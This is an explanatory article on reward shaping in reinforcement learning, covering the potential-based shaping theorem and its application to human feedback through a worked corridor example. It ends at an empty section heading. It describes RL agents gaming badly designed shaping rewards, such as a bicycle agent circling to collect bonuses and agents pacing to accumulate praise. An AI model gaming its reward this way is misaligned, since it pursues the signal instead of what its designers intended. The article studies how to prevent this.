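# Reward shaping from human feedback and the potential-based condition

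## Reinforcement learning, shaping and the human trainer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Reward shaping gives the agent extra reward along the way so that it learns faster. The extra reward can come from a formula that a programmer wrote in advance, or from a person who watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. The designer usually wants the agent to learn the same behaviour it would have learned anyway, but sooner. However, the agent may learn different behaviour if that is a better way to collect the extra reward.

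### The task and its solution

Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). Farahmand (2025), in the textbook draft *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The reward is a single number that the agent receives after each action. It may also depend on the state the agent reaches, which suits shaping because shaping mostly concerns moves from one state to another.

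A corridor with four states, 0 to 3, serves as an example. The agent can step left or right in states 1 and 2, but only right in state 0. State 3 is the goal, and stepping into it gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. All other steps give a reward of 0.

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the return is the total reward that a run of behaviour brings in, with later rewards counting for less:

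return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. Farahmand compares it to inflation, where a dollar next year buys less than a dollar now, so a γ of 0.9 corresponds to inflation of about 11% per step. An agent that walks straight from state 0 to the goal collects rewards of 0, 0 and 10, so with γ = 0.9 its return is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. If γ were 0, only the next reward would count, so the best action would be the one with the largest immediate reward.

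The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following that policy. Farahmand ranks one policy at least as high as another only if its value is at least as high in every state. Some pairs of policies can't be ranked this way, but a finite MDP with γ below 1 always has at least one optimal policy, meaning one that no other policy beats in any state. If the agent can observe the full state, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. In the corridor, the only optimal policy is "always right", with values of 8.1, 9 and 10 in states 0, 1 and 2. A policy that tosses a fair coin in states 1 and 2 eventually reaches the goal, but its values are only about 5.2, 5.7 and 7.6.

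A Q-value attaches the same kind of number to an action. The optimal Q-value of an action in a state is the return from taking that action once and behaving optimally ever after. The advantage of the action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, so an optimal action has advantage zero and any other action has a negative one, equal to what the agent loses by that single mistake. These are the optimal numbers for the corridor at γ = 0.9:

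| State | Action | Next state | Task reward | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | 1 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 1 | right | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | left | 0 | 0 | 7.29 | −1.71 |
| 2 | right | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | left | 1 | 0 | 8.1 | −1.9 |

For instance, stepping left from state 2 gives no reward and takes the agent to state 1, which has a value of 9. Discounting that value by one step gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

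The corridor is an episodic task, which ends when the agent reaches a terminal state. A continuing task, such as running a chemical plant, has no such end, so γ must stay below 1 to keep the sum of discounted rewards finite. Farahmand shows how to treat an episodic task as a continuing one by having the terminal state lead only to itself, with a reward of zero each time.

Where zero falls on the reward scale can affect which behaviour is best. In one of Farahmand's exercises, an agent gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, with no discounting, so shorter routes are better. Adding 1 to every reward makes each step worth 0 and reaching the goal worth 1, so a slow route is as good as a fast one. The constant makes a difference because the agent collects it only while the episode lasts, and the agent's behaviour determines how long that is.

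### Learning from a reward that comes rarely

The numbers in the table are easy to work out for someone who knows the corridor. The agent doesn't know it, and has to estimate them from experience. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is the standard simple method. The agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s', it adjusts one entry:

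Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a' available in s'. The first two terms in the bracket add the reward just received to the discounted value of the best-looking action in the new state, which gives a new estimate of the value of the action just taken. The whole bracket is the gap between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap to close. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries a random one, since otherwise it might never discover that its estimates are wrong. If it keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the optimal Q-values.

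In the corridor, every estimate starts at zero and α is 0.5. However long the agent wanders in its first episode, no estimate changes until it steps from state 2 into the goal, which raises Q(2, right) to 5. If it walks straight to the goal in the second episode, the step out of state 0 changes nothing, because every estimate in state 1 is still zero. The step from state 1 to state 2 raises Q(1, right) to 2.25, half of 0.9 × 5, and the step into the goal raises Q(2, right) to 7.5. State 0 gets its first non-zero estimate in the third episode at the earliest. The non-zero estimates spread backwards from the goal, here one state per episode.

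Information about the reward cannot start spreading back to earlier states until the agent has reached the goal once, and before that the agent can find the goal only by chance. An agent that picks left or right at random needs 9 steps on average to get from state 0 to state 3, against 3 for the direct route. The average grows with the square of the corridor's length, so reaching a goal at state 100 takes 10,000 random steps on average. If every wrong step sent the agent back to state 0, reaching a goal at state 20 for the first time would take about 1.6 million steps.

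Real tasks are often closer to the second case. Bahrpeyma (2026), in a review of the field titled *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot arm that receives a reward only after it has reached for, grasped and placed an object. Such rewards are rare and late, so even after a success it is hard to work out which of the many earlier actions deserve credit. According to Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the designer of a conventional learner in a complex domain must either oversimplify the task or provide a large amount of training experience.

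### Shaping, and shaping by a person

Animal trainers face the same problem and have a well-known solution. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of training a dog to fetch its owner's slippers. The dog may never do this on its own, so a trainer who waits for the complete behavior may never get to reward it. Instead, the trainer rewards the dog for going into the closet at the word "slippers", then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and so on.

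The computational version adds a shaping reward F to the task reward R, which the environment gives and which defines the best behaviour. The agent learns from R + F, but the designer still judges it by R alone. F can be positive or negative. In the corridor, a programmer might give a small bonus for each step towards the goal. Parr's trainer changes what earns a reward as the dog improves, whereas in classical reward shaping F stays fixed, so the agent keeps earning the bonus for the closet long after it has learned to go there.

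Bahrpeyma splits the theory of shaping into two questions: when is a solution to the shaped task also a solution to the original one, and when is the shaped task easier? Theorists have good answers to the first question but only partial answers to the second. A designer needs both, because a shaping reward of zero preserves the solution without making the task any easier.

To write F in advance, a programmer needs to know which steps make progress. It is often much easier to recognise progress on sight, so a human trainer can watch the agent and, after an action, press a key or say "right" or "wrong". This evaluative feedback grades what the agent has just done without demonstrating what to do instead. *Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, describes the usual way of giving it to a learner, which is to turn "right" into +1 and "wrong" into −1. The resulting number, the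 human reward, can then replace r in the update rule.

The trainer's feedback speeds up learning in the corridor. Suppose the agent, with all its estimates at zero, steps from state 1 to state 2 for the first time and the trainer says "right". With α at 0.5, Q(1, right) immediately rises to 0.5. The agent now prefers the correct action in state 1, although it has never reached the goal. It took two episodes to learn this preference from the environment's reward alone.

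A trainer who says "right" means to tell the learner which step was good, but the learner receives the word as a numerical reward and will try to collect as much of that reward as it can. The word doesn't determine how large the reward should be, and whether it is 1 or 100 matters a great deal in a task whose goal gives a reward of 10.

Human trainers are also inconsistent sources of reward. Griffith and colleagues characterise a trainer by two probabilities. The feedback likelihood L is the probability that the trainer gives any signal after an action, and the feedback consistency C is the probability that a signal agrees with the optimal policy. A formula for F has an L of 1 because it gives a reward on every step that qualifies. A person's L is lower because people get bored, look away or can't keep up. Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the right answer and that C is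 lowered by errors between what the person means and what the agent receives, as when someone presses the wrong key. At a C of 0.5 the feedback carries no information. Real trainers may also be mistaken about the task itself.

### Adding to the task reward or replacing it

Designers have used human reward in two ways that look almost the same in code and need quite different standards of success.

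In the first case, the environment already has a task reward and the human reward is added to it. The agent ought to learn whatever was optimal before the trainer arrived, so it makes sense to demand policy invariance, meaning that adding the shaping reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. In the corridor, "always right" must remain the only optimal policy, however the trainer praises and scolds. Policy invariance concerns only the best behaviour under the new reward, so it does not guarantee that an agent behaves well halfway through training or reaches the optimum any sooner. Nor does it correct a task reward that fails to capture what the designer wanted.

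In the second use, the agent learns only from the person's judgement, with no task reward. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) distinguish this case from shaping proper in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that someone normally has to write a reward function before learning starts, and that it has to give an accurate number for any state the agent might reach. Alternatively, a person can observe each state and action and return a number on the spot. The paper cites TAMER, a framework by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in which the agent learns from a trainer's signals in this way. Bahrpeyma classes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use on large language models, as replacement too. In that method, people compare pairs of outputs, and a model fitted to their choices supplies the reward.

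When a trainer's feedback replaces the task reward, there is no other reward whose optimal policies could stay the same, so policy invariance has no meaning unless someone separately argues that the feedback is tied to an original task. The test is whether the agent ends up doing what the trainer wants. Suppose a trainer praises the agent in the corridor for pacing between states 1 and 2, and the agent learns to pace. If the praise replaced the reward of 10 at the goal and the trainer wanted pacing, the training worked. If the praise was meant to help the agent reach the goal, the training failed, even though the trainer pressed the same keys and the agent behaves the same way.

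The two uses can share a difficulty. A learner that maximises the sum of human reward over time tries to accumulate praise, while the trainer was most likely only commenting on the last action. TAMER avoids this because its agent picks the action with the highest predicted immediate human reward, which amounts to a γ of 0. With a γ close to 1, a trainer who wants the agent to reach the goal can end up with one that paces instead, even under replacement, if the praise along the way adds up to more than the praise for arriving. Replacement can therefore still have the problems of shaping, even though the formal requirement no longer applies.

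Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that a shaping reward added to a task's own reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies, whatever the task's transitions and rewards, only if it is a difference of potentials, which are numbers assigned to states. Griffith and colleagues argue that human feedback violates this condition because it is infrequent and sometimes wrong. What does an agent learn when a person's approval is added to its reward? And can a designer keep the faster learning that approval brings without losing the behaviour that the task rewards or the trainer wants?

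## The potential-based condition: what it says and why it holds

In the best-known failure of reward shaping, an agent learned to ride a bicycle in circles. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained the agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they gave it extra reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. The agent learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It spent about half of each circle heading towards the goal and earning reward, and the other half heading away without penalty. Randløv and Alstrøm noted that their reward function rewarded this behaviour.

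A lecture on the theorem of Ng and colleagues illustrates the problem with a row of four states that leads to a goal, with no discounting. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To get the agent there sooner, a designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal. A step forward now gives +2 and a step back gives −1, so stepping forward and back earns a net reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it started. The agent can always earn more by repeating this once more before going to the goal, so it never has a reason to finish.

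In this example, subtracting 3 for every step back fixes the problem. Going forward and back then gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

Slides from a course at Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem with a robot footballer. The designer wants goals but also rewards the robot for getting the ball, and the rewards for touching the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring. In the slides' version of the bicycle problem, the extra reward is for staying upright. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, an agent may do best by riding in circles and collecting that reward.

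Ng and colleagues traced well-known "bugs" of this kind to a single cause, an extra reward that was not a difference of potentials.

### The condition

The designer can choose the potential Φ of each state freely, except that a terminal state must have a potential of zero. A shaping reward is potential-based if, for every step from a state s to a state s',

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor of the task itself. The action a does not appear on the right-hand side, so two actions that lead from the same state to the same next state must earn the same shaping reward.

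The potential is like height. With γ = 1, the shaping reward is the agent's change in height, so it adds up to zero over any walk that ends where it began. The formula includes γ because the agent discounts later rewards.

In the corridor from the previous section, a natural potential is minus the number of steps to the goal. This gives −3, −2 and −1 in states 0, 1 and 2, and 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.9, the shaping reward for moving from state 0 to state 1 is 0.9 × (−2) − (−3) = 1.2. The other steps towards the goal give 1.1 and 1, while stepping left gives −0.7 from state 1 and −0.8 from state 2.

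The theorem has two halves. Both take the states, the actions, γ and F as fixed and ask what happens as the rest of the task varies:

- If F is potential-based, then for **every** choice of transition probabilities and task reward R, the optimal policies under R + F are exactly the optimal policies under R.
- If F is not potential-based, then there is **some** choice of transition probabilities and task reward for which the best policy under R + F is not optimal under R.

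If γ = 1, the theorem also requires the agent to eventually reach an end state whatever it does, since otherwise the sums might not be finite. Ng and colleagues qualify the second half of the theorem, saying that any other change to the reward may produce worse policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

Both halves also hold for tasks with several learners. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved them in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* for games in which each player has its own reward and may have its own potential. In these games, Nash equilibria take the place of optimal policies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. An MDP is the special case with one player.

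### Why potential-based shaping leaves the best policy alone

Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. Its shaping rewards, with the usual discounting, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to the potential of every other state along the way. Only the two ends remain:

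total shaping reward = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends in a terminal state, Φ(s_N) is zero. If it never ends and γ is below 1, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks towards zero because the potentials in a finite MDP are bounded. In both cases the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state.

In the corridor, the discounted shaping reward from state 0 totals 3. The direct route collects 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 3. An agent that steps back and forth between states 0 and 1 forever collects 1.2 and −0.7 alternately, for a discounted sum of (1.2 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.81) = 3. The direct route also earns the task reward, worth 8.1 from state 0, so its return is 8.1 higher with or without shaping.

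The same cancellation applies whatever action the agent takes first and whatever policy it follows afterwards, so for every policy the Q-values satisfy

shaped Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping subtracts the same number from every action in a state. It therefore cannot change which action is best, or by how much. In the corridor:

| State | Action | F | Original Q-value | Φ of the state | Shaped Q-value | Advantage, before and after |
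|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | 1.2 | 8.1 | −3 | 11.1 | 0 |
| 1 | right | 1.1 | 9 | −2 | 11 | 0 |
| 1 | left | −0.7 | 7.29 | −2 | 9.29 | −1.71 |
| 2 | right | 1 | 10 | −1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | left | −0.8 | 8.1 | −1 | 9.1 | −1.9 |

There is also a proof that does not follow the agent along its path, and Ng and colleagues use it. The optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which sets the Q-value of an action equal to the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the expectation:

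Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q(s', a') − Φ(s') ) ]

E is the average over possible next states. The terms γΦ(s') − Φ(s) are the shaping reward, so this is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q − Φ in place of Q. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q − Φ must be the optimal Q-function of the shaped task.

The identity holds for every policy, so it is useful for agents that don't reach an optimal policy, as most don't in practice. If a policy's return is 0.5 below the best possible under R + F, it is also 0.5 below the best possible under R.

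### Loops

People often summarise the theorem by saying that the agent cannot profit from going round in a loop. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, puts it this way too. This is exactly right when γ = 1, because the potentials cancel and every loop sums to zero. When γ is below 1, a loop of n steps that starts and ends in state s has a discounted sum of

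(γⁿ − 1)Φ(s)

This is positive if Φ(s) is negative. In the corridor, one trip from state 0 to state 1 and back gives a net reward of (0.81 − 1) × (−3) = 0.57.

The agent still gains nothing overall, because the loop delays all later rewards. From state 0, the discounted shaping reward still to come is 3. One loop earns 0.57 and returns the agent to state 0 two steps later, when the remaining 3 is worth only 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, so the total is still 3. The loop also delays the reward at the goal, which leaves the agent worse off by 19% of 8.1, about 1.54.

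If Φ(s) is positive, the agent loses shaping reward on the loop, and the same argument works in reverse. A designer who looks for positive loops by adding up F without discounting would therefore wrongly flag the corridor, where the trip from 0 to 1 and back sums to +0.5. The bicycle bonus is dangerous because its discounted total depends on how the agent rides.

### Where an episode stops

The proof above relied on the terminal state having zero potential, which is easy to overlook because the agent takes no action there. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that Ng and colleagues reasonably left the shaping reward undefined for actions taken from goal states, but did not specify the goal state's potential. That potential matters because it is part of the reward for the step that reaches the goal.

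His example has a state with potential 0 and two actions, each leading to a different terminal state. One terminal state gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The other gives no task reward and has a potential of 1,000. The agent should go to the first. With shaping, it gets 100 + 10γ for going to the first and 1,000γ for going to the second. At γ = 0.9 these returns are 109 and 900, and the wrong choice has the higher return for any γ above 10/99. The shaping reward has the potential-based form, but the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains, and its size depends on the agent's actions.

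Discounting can cause trouble even with a single goal. Suppose the designer of the corridor lowers every potential by 20, including the goal's, to −23, −22, −21 and −20. The differences between potentials stay the same, but the change adds 2 to the reward for every step, and the agent collects this only while the episode lasts. Going straight to the goal from state 0 is now worth 16.52, while pacing between states 0 and 1 forever is worth 23, so the optimal agent never reaches the goal. If the designer resets only the goal's potential to zero, the direct route is worth 31.1 and pacing is still worth 23, which restores the original gap of 8.1.

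Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step instead. This doesn't work, because the states just before the goals can have the same misleading potentials. An agent that enters a state with a potential of 1,000 and then finishes keeps the shaping reward for entering that state. If the potential at the end is zero, the shaping reward on the last step is −1,000, which takes that reward back.

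His rule is that the potential must be zero in the state where an episode ends. This includes episodes that end because time has run out, so the final state may be an ordinary one. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

### Why no other form is safe in every task

The proof of the theorem's second half starts with any shaping reward F that isn't potential-based and constructs a task in which adding F changes the optimal policy. The construction depends on whether F varies with the action.

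Suppose F depends on the action, so that in some state s the actions a and b can both lead to s', but F gives d more for a than for b, with d > 0. Consider a task in which both actions always lead to s', so that everything afterward is the same for both. Let the task reward R be d/2 for b and zero for a. Then b is better by d/2 under R, but a is better by d/2 under R + F. An agent trained on R + F will therefore learn to choose a, the worse action for the task.

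Now suppose that F depends only on the two states, and let z be the terminal state. If F were potential-based with Φ(z) = 0, a step straight from s to z would earn −Φ(s). So there is only one potential that F could possibly come from, namely Φ(s) = −F(s, z). Since F isn't potential-based, this candidate must give the wrong answer for some step, say from u to v. The error is

d = F(u, v) + γF(v, z) − F(u, z)

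This quantity is the shaping reward for going from u to z through v, minus the shaping reward for going directly from u to z. It is zero for any potential-based F because the potentials cancel.

Suppose the agent in state u can either go straight to z or go to v, from where every action leads to z. If d is positive, let the task reward be d/2 for going straight and zero otherwise. Going straight is then the best policy, but shaping adds d to the detour, which makes the detour better by d/2. If d is negative, let the task reward be −d/2 for the step to v and zero otherwise. The detour is then the best policy, but shaping makes the agent avoid it. When u and v are the same state, the detour means staying in u, and the same rewards still work for γ below 1.

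A continuing task has no terminal state, but any state in which the agent can remain forever will serve as z. If F gives a constant reward for remaining there, we first subtract that constant from F everywhere. This makes no difference when γ is below 1, because a constant reward is itself the discounted difference of a constant potential.

Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 1 for every step that brings it nearer to the goal, with no penalty for going back. This is essentially the bonus Randløv and Alstrøm used in their bicycle task. The candidate potential is −1 in states 0, 1 and 2, so the step from 1 to 2 should earn 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1. It earns 1, so d is 0.9. The construction therefore gives a corridor with a shortcut from state 1 to the goal. Going through state 2 earns bonuses worth 1.9, while the shortcut earns 1. If the task reward favours the shortcut by 0.45, an agent trained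 with the bonus will still go through state 2.

That corridor differs from the original one, where a bonus of 1 leaves "always right" as the only optimal policy. In the original, pacing between states 1 and 2 forever is worth at most 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, while going to the goal from state 2 is worth 11. Pacing would become the better choice only if the bonus exceeded about 2.68. Equivalently, a bonus of 1 is harmful only if the goal reward is below about 3.74.

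The second half of the theorem means only that a shaping reward without the potential-based form is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy in every task. People sometimes misread it as meaning that any such reward ruins the policy. Whether a particular bonus does harm in a particular task depends on the sizes of the rewards, the discount factor and which steps are possible. The bonus may well be harmless, but the designer would have to work this out for the task at hand, and usually lacks the information to do so.

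### Choosing a potential

The theorem requires only that Φ be zero at the end, so even a potential that points the wrong way preserves the optimal policy. In the corridor, a potential equal to plus the number of steps to the goal would reward the agent for going backwards, but "always right" would remain optimal. The choice of potential affects only how fast the agent learns, and this one would presumably slow learning.

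The ideal potential is V*, the optimal value of each state. Ng and colleagues noted that the shaped task then has an optimal value of zero everywhere, which makes it easy to learn. In the corridor, the potentials are 8.1, 9, 10 and 0. The combined reward R + F is 0 for every step to the right. For example, the step into the goal gives 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0. The combined reward is −1.71 for stepping left from state 1 and −1.9 for stepping left from state 2.

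These are the advantages in the table above. In general, when Φ = V*, the expected value of R + F for an action is

E[ R + γV*(s') ] − V*(s) = Q(s, a) − V*(s)

which is the definition of the advantage. All the later consequences of a step have moved into the reward for that step. An agent that looks no further than its next reward, with γ = 0, would choose correctly in every state, and the delay that made the corridor slow to learn has gone.

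A designer who knew V* would already know how to solve the task, so in practice designers have to guess it. Ng and colleagues tested such guesses in a grid world, where the agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the opposite corner. A move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. They reasoned that a move towards the goal makes about 0.8 steps of progress on average, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential, which has the right shape but the wrong scale.

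In a harder version the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Here the potential depended on progress through the list:

Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. For a given t the potential is −0.9t at the start and −0.1t with all four flags in hand, rising by a fifth of t with each flag. They compared this with a more finely tuned estimate as well as with no shaping. In their abstract, Ng and colleagues report that distance-based and subgoal-based potentials can lead to substantial reductions in learning time. These are small artificial tasks in which a good guess is easy to make, so the results show that the method can work but don't tell a designer how well it will do where nobody knows roughly how far away the goal is.

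### Shaping as a set of starting estimates

Wiewiora found a simpler way to look at potential-based shaping by comparing two Q-learning agents. One starts with some table of estimates and receives the shaping reward. The other starts with the same table, but with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s, and receives no shaping reward. He proved that if the two agents have the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount.

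The corridor shows why. Suppose the first agent's estimates start at zero, and the second's start at −3, −2 and −1 for the actions in states 0, 1 and 2. Each agent steps from state 1 to state 2, with a learning rate of 0.5. The first receives a shaping reward of 1.1 and raises its estimate by 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55. The second receives no reward, but its error term, the discounted estimate for state 2 minus the estimate for state 1, is 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.1, so it also raises its estimate by 0.55. The general proof is by induction. As long as the two agents' estimates have changed by equal amounts so far, the next update has the same error term for both.

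The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions, such as picking the highest estimate, with or without an occasional random action, depend only on the differences between those actions' estimates. Agents that use such a rule will therefore also choose each action with the same probability.

Potential-based shaping is also safe because it amounts to a choice of starting estimates, and Q-learning, under the usual conditions, converges to the optimal Q-values from any starting estimates. Shaping can therefore change how learning proceeds but not its final result. The bicycle bonus is different because the agent receives it on every lap, so more experience doesn't remove its effect.

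Wiewiora extends the equivalence to other learning rules of the same family. If a task has few enough states for a table, he recommends including the potential in the initial estimates and leaving the algorithm unchanged. With continuous states, it is less obvious how to set the initial estimates, and he suggests that shaping may still be useful, especially for an agent with a limited representation of the state. The potential can be any function of the state, including one that the agent's representation could not express.

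It also means that a bad potential can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the agent has to reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the initial estimates are below the true values, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the estimates are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because the actions the agent tries turn out worse than estimated and it moves on to others. Grześ mentions a similar condition for agents that build a model of the environment: a potential at least as high as V* in every state preserves their optimistic exploration. Minus the distance to the goal fails this test in the corridor, where the true values are positive. It still guides the agent well because it increases toward the goal, but this depends on knowing which way the goal lies.

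### Other changes that keep the best policy

The bonus of 1 in the corridor is an example of a reward change that preserves the optimal policy without being potential-based. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes do this when the transition probabilities and γ are fixed. Their answer is that a new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one if and only if there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

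E[ R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s') ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a was optimal under the old reward. Ψ turns out to be the optimal value function of the new task. To build such a reward, choose any values at all for the states, set the rewards of the optimal actions so that they just reach those values, and give all other actions anything less. How much less is up to the designer.

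For the corridor with a bonus of 1, the values Ψ are 10.81, 10.9 and 11 in states 0, 1 and 2. Stepping left is worth 9.73 from state 1 and 9.81 from state 2. Both are below the value of the state, so the condition holds. But the margin, which is the value lost by stepping left, has shrunk from 1.71 to about 1.17 in state 1 and from 1.9 to 1.19 in state 2. The margins narrow further as the bonus grows, and the margin in state 2 reaches zero at a bonus of about 2.68.

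Potential-based shaping leaves those margins untouched. Skalse and colleagues make this precise with an agent that chooses each action with a probability that depends on its advantage, so it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The reward changes that leave this agent's behaviour the same are potential-based shaping, what they call S'-redistribution, and combinations of the two. S'-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same. For instance, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, adding 1 to the reward for reaching one and subtracting 1 from the reward for reaching the other makes no difference on average. Changing the reward for a step that can never happen also makes no difference.

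In a fixed task, potential-based shaping is a small part of the shaping that keeps the same optimal policies. But checking whether a reward belongs to the wider class requires knowing which actions are optimal, which is what training was meant to find out. Membership in that class also depends on the transitions. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward altered by S'-redistribution in one environment can become essentially arbitrary, on average, for the state–action pairs whose transitions differ in another. This would be a problem for a robot trained in a simulator that doesn't quite match the real world. A designer can verify the potential-based form by looking at F alone, whatever the environment's transitions are.

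Skalse and colleagues also caution that keeping the same optimal policies may not be enough if the learning algorithm never finds one. It may then be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies. Potential-based shaping does this from any given starting state s, since it subtracts the same Φ(s) from the return of every policy. The corridor bonus can change the ranking even when it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With a bonus of 2.6, "always right" is still the only optimal policy. But an agent that starts in state 1 and paces between states 1 and 2 forever collects about 13.7, while one that tosses a fair coin in those two states can expect about 13.5. On the task reward alone, the pacing agent earns nothing and the coin-tossing agent can expect about 5.7.

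As Bahrpeyma stresses, this form of the guarantee applies to a potential that stays fixed throughout training. Researchers have since extended it to potentials that change over time and to potentials defined on state-action pairs.

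## What missing and mistaken feedback do to the condition

Griffith and colleagues object to human reward because feedback may be rare or may sometimes contradict the best behaviour, which they describe as "violating the necessary and sufficient condition that a shaping function be potential-based". They cite Ng and colleagues for the condition but give no derivation. Navidi (2020), in *Human / AI Interaction Loop Training*, repeats the objection, also without a derivation. The calculations below, which come from neither paper, apply the theorem to the corridor, where a trainer has five different steps to judge. They show that the claim is partly right.

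### A trainer who never misses a step and never errs

Suppose the trainer says "right" after every step to the right and "wrong" after every step to the left, and the learner adds +1 or −1 to the task reward. With no discounting, this signal is potential-based. The potential is Φ = s − 3, which is −3, −2, −1 and 0 in states 0 to 3, and each step changes it by the value of the label. The labels add up to 3 on every route from state 0 to the goal, even if the learner doubles back.

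With γ = 0.9, no potential function fits this feedback. The goal must have a potential of zero, so the +1 for stepping into it requires Φ(2) = −1. The +1 for stepping from state 1 to state 2 then requires Φ(1) = −1.9. But the −1 for stepping back from state 2 to state 1 requires 0.9 × Φ(1) + 1 = −1, so Φ(1) would also have to be about −2.22.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives a quicker test. It develops a version of calculus in which a potential-based reward is the gradient of its potential, and proves that such a reward adds up to the same discounted total along any two routes with the same start, end and number of steps. From state 1, an agent that goes to state 2 and back earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, while one that goes to state 0 and back earns −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. The totals differ, so the labels are not potential-based.

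A flawless trainer therefore breaks the condition whenever the task has discounting. The violation is small when γ is close to 1. At 0.99, the value Griffith and colleagues used in their experiments, the two trips earn 0.01 and −0.01. The violation can be much larger when actions have random outcomes. A trainer who judges actions may say "wrong" when the agent tries to go left but slips to the right, and "right" when it goes right on purpose, although the formula requires the same reward for both moves.

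Human feedback can violate the potential-based condition without changing which policies are optimal. Suppose that in a continuing task, a trainer gives +1 to every optimal action and −1 to every other action, on every step, forever. An optimal policy collects the most task reward possible, and because it never receives −1, it also collects the most human reward possible, 1/(1 − γ). Any policy that makes mistakes gets less of both. The optimal policies under the sum are therefore the same as those of the original task, whatever the size of the labels. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the labels raise the value of every state by 1/(1 − γ) and widen the margin of every wrong action by 2, whereas potential-based shaping leaves the margins unchanged.

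The one small exception is when several actions are equally good and the trainer praises only one of them. The set of optimal policies then shrinks to the ones the trainer favours, which technically breaks policy invariance but does not reduce performance on the task. Griffith and colleagues avoided the issue in their simulations by subtracting 10 from the environment's reward for all but one of the optimal actions.

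This is compatible with the second half of the theorem, which holds the signal fixed while the task varies. A good trainer who knows that the task has changed will change the labels too.

Jenner and colleagues prove a stronger version of this half of the theorem, in which the designer already knows which moves are possible. It requires that, wherever a state can lead to two different states, the agent has different actions that can lead to them. The corridor meets this requirement, so the ±1 labels must do harm in some task that uses the corridor's own moves. One such task pays 0.1 for each step from state 1 to state 0 and nothing at the goal. The best policy is to pace between states 0 and 1 forever. With the old labels added, pacing from state 1 is worth 0 and walking to the goal is worth 1.9. However, a trainer who noticed the change of task would stop giving the old labels.

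### Tasks that end

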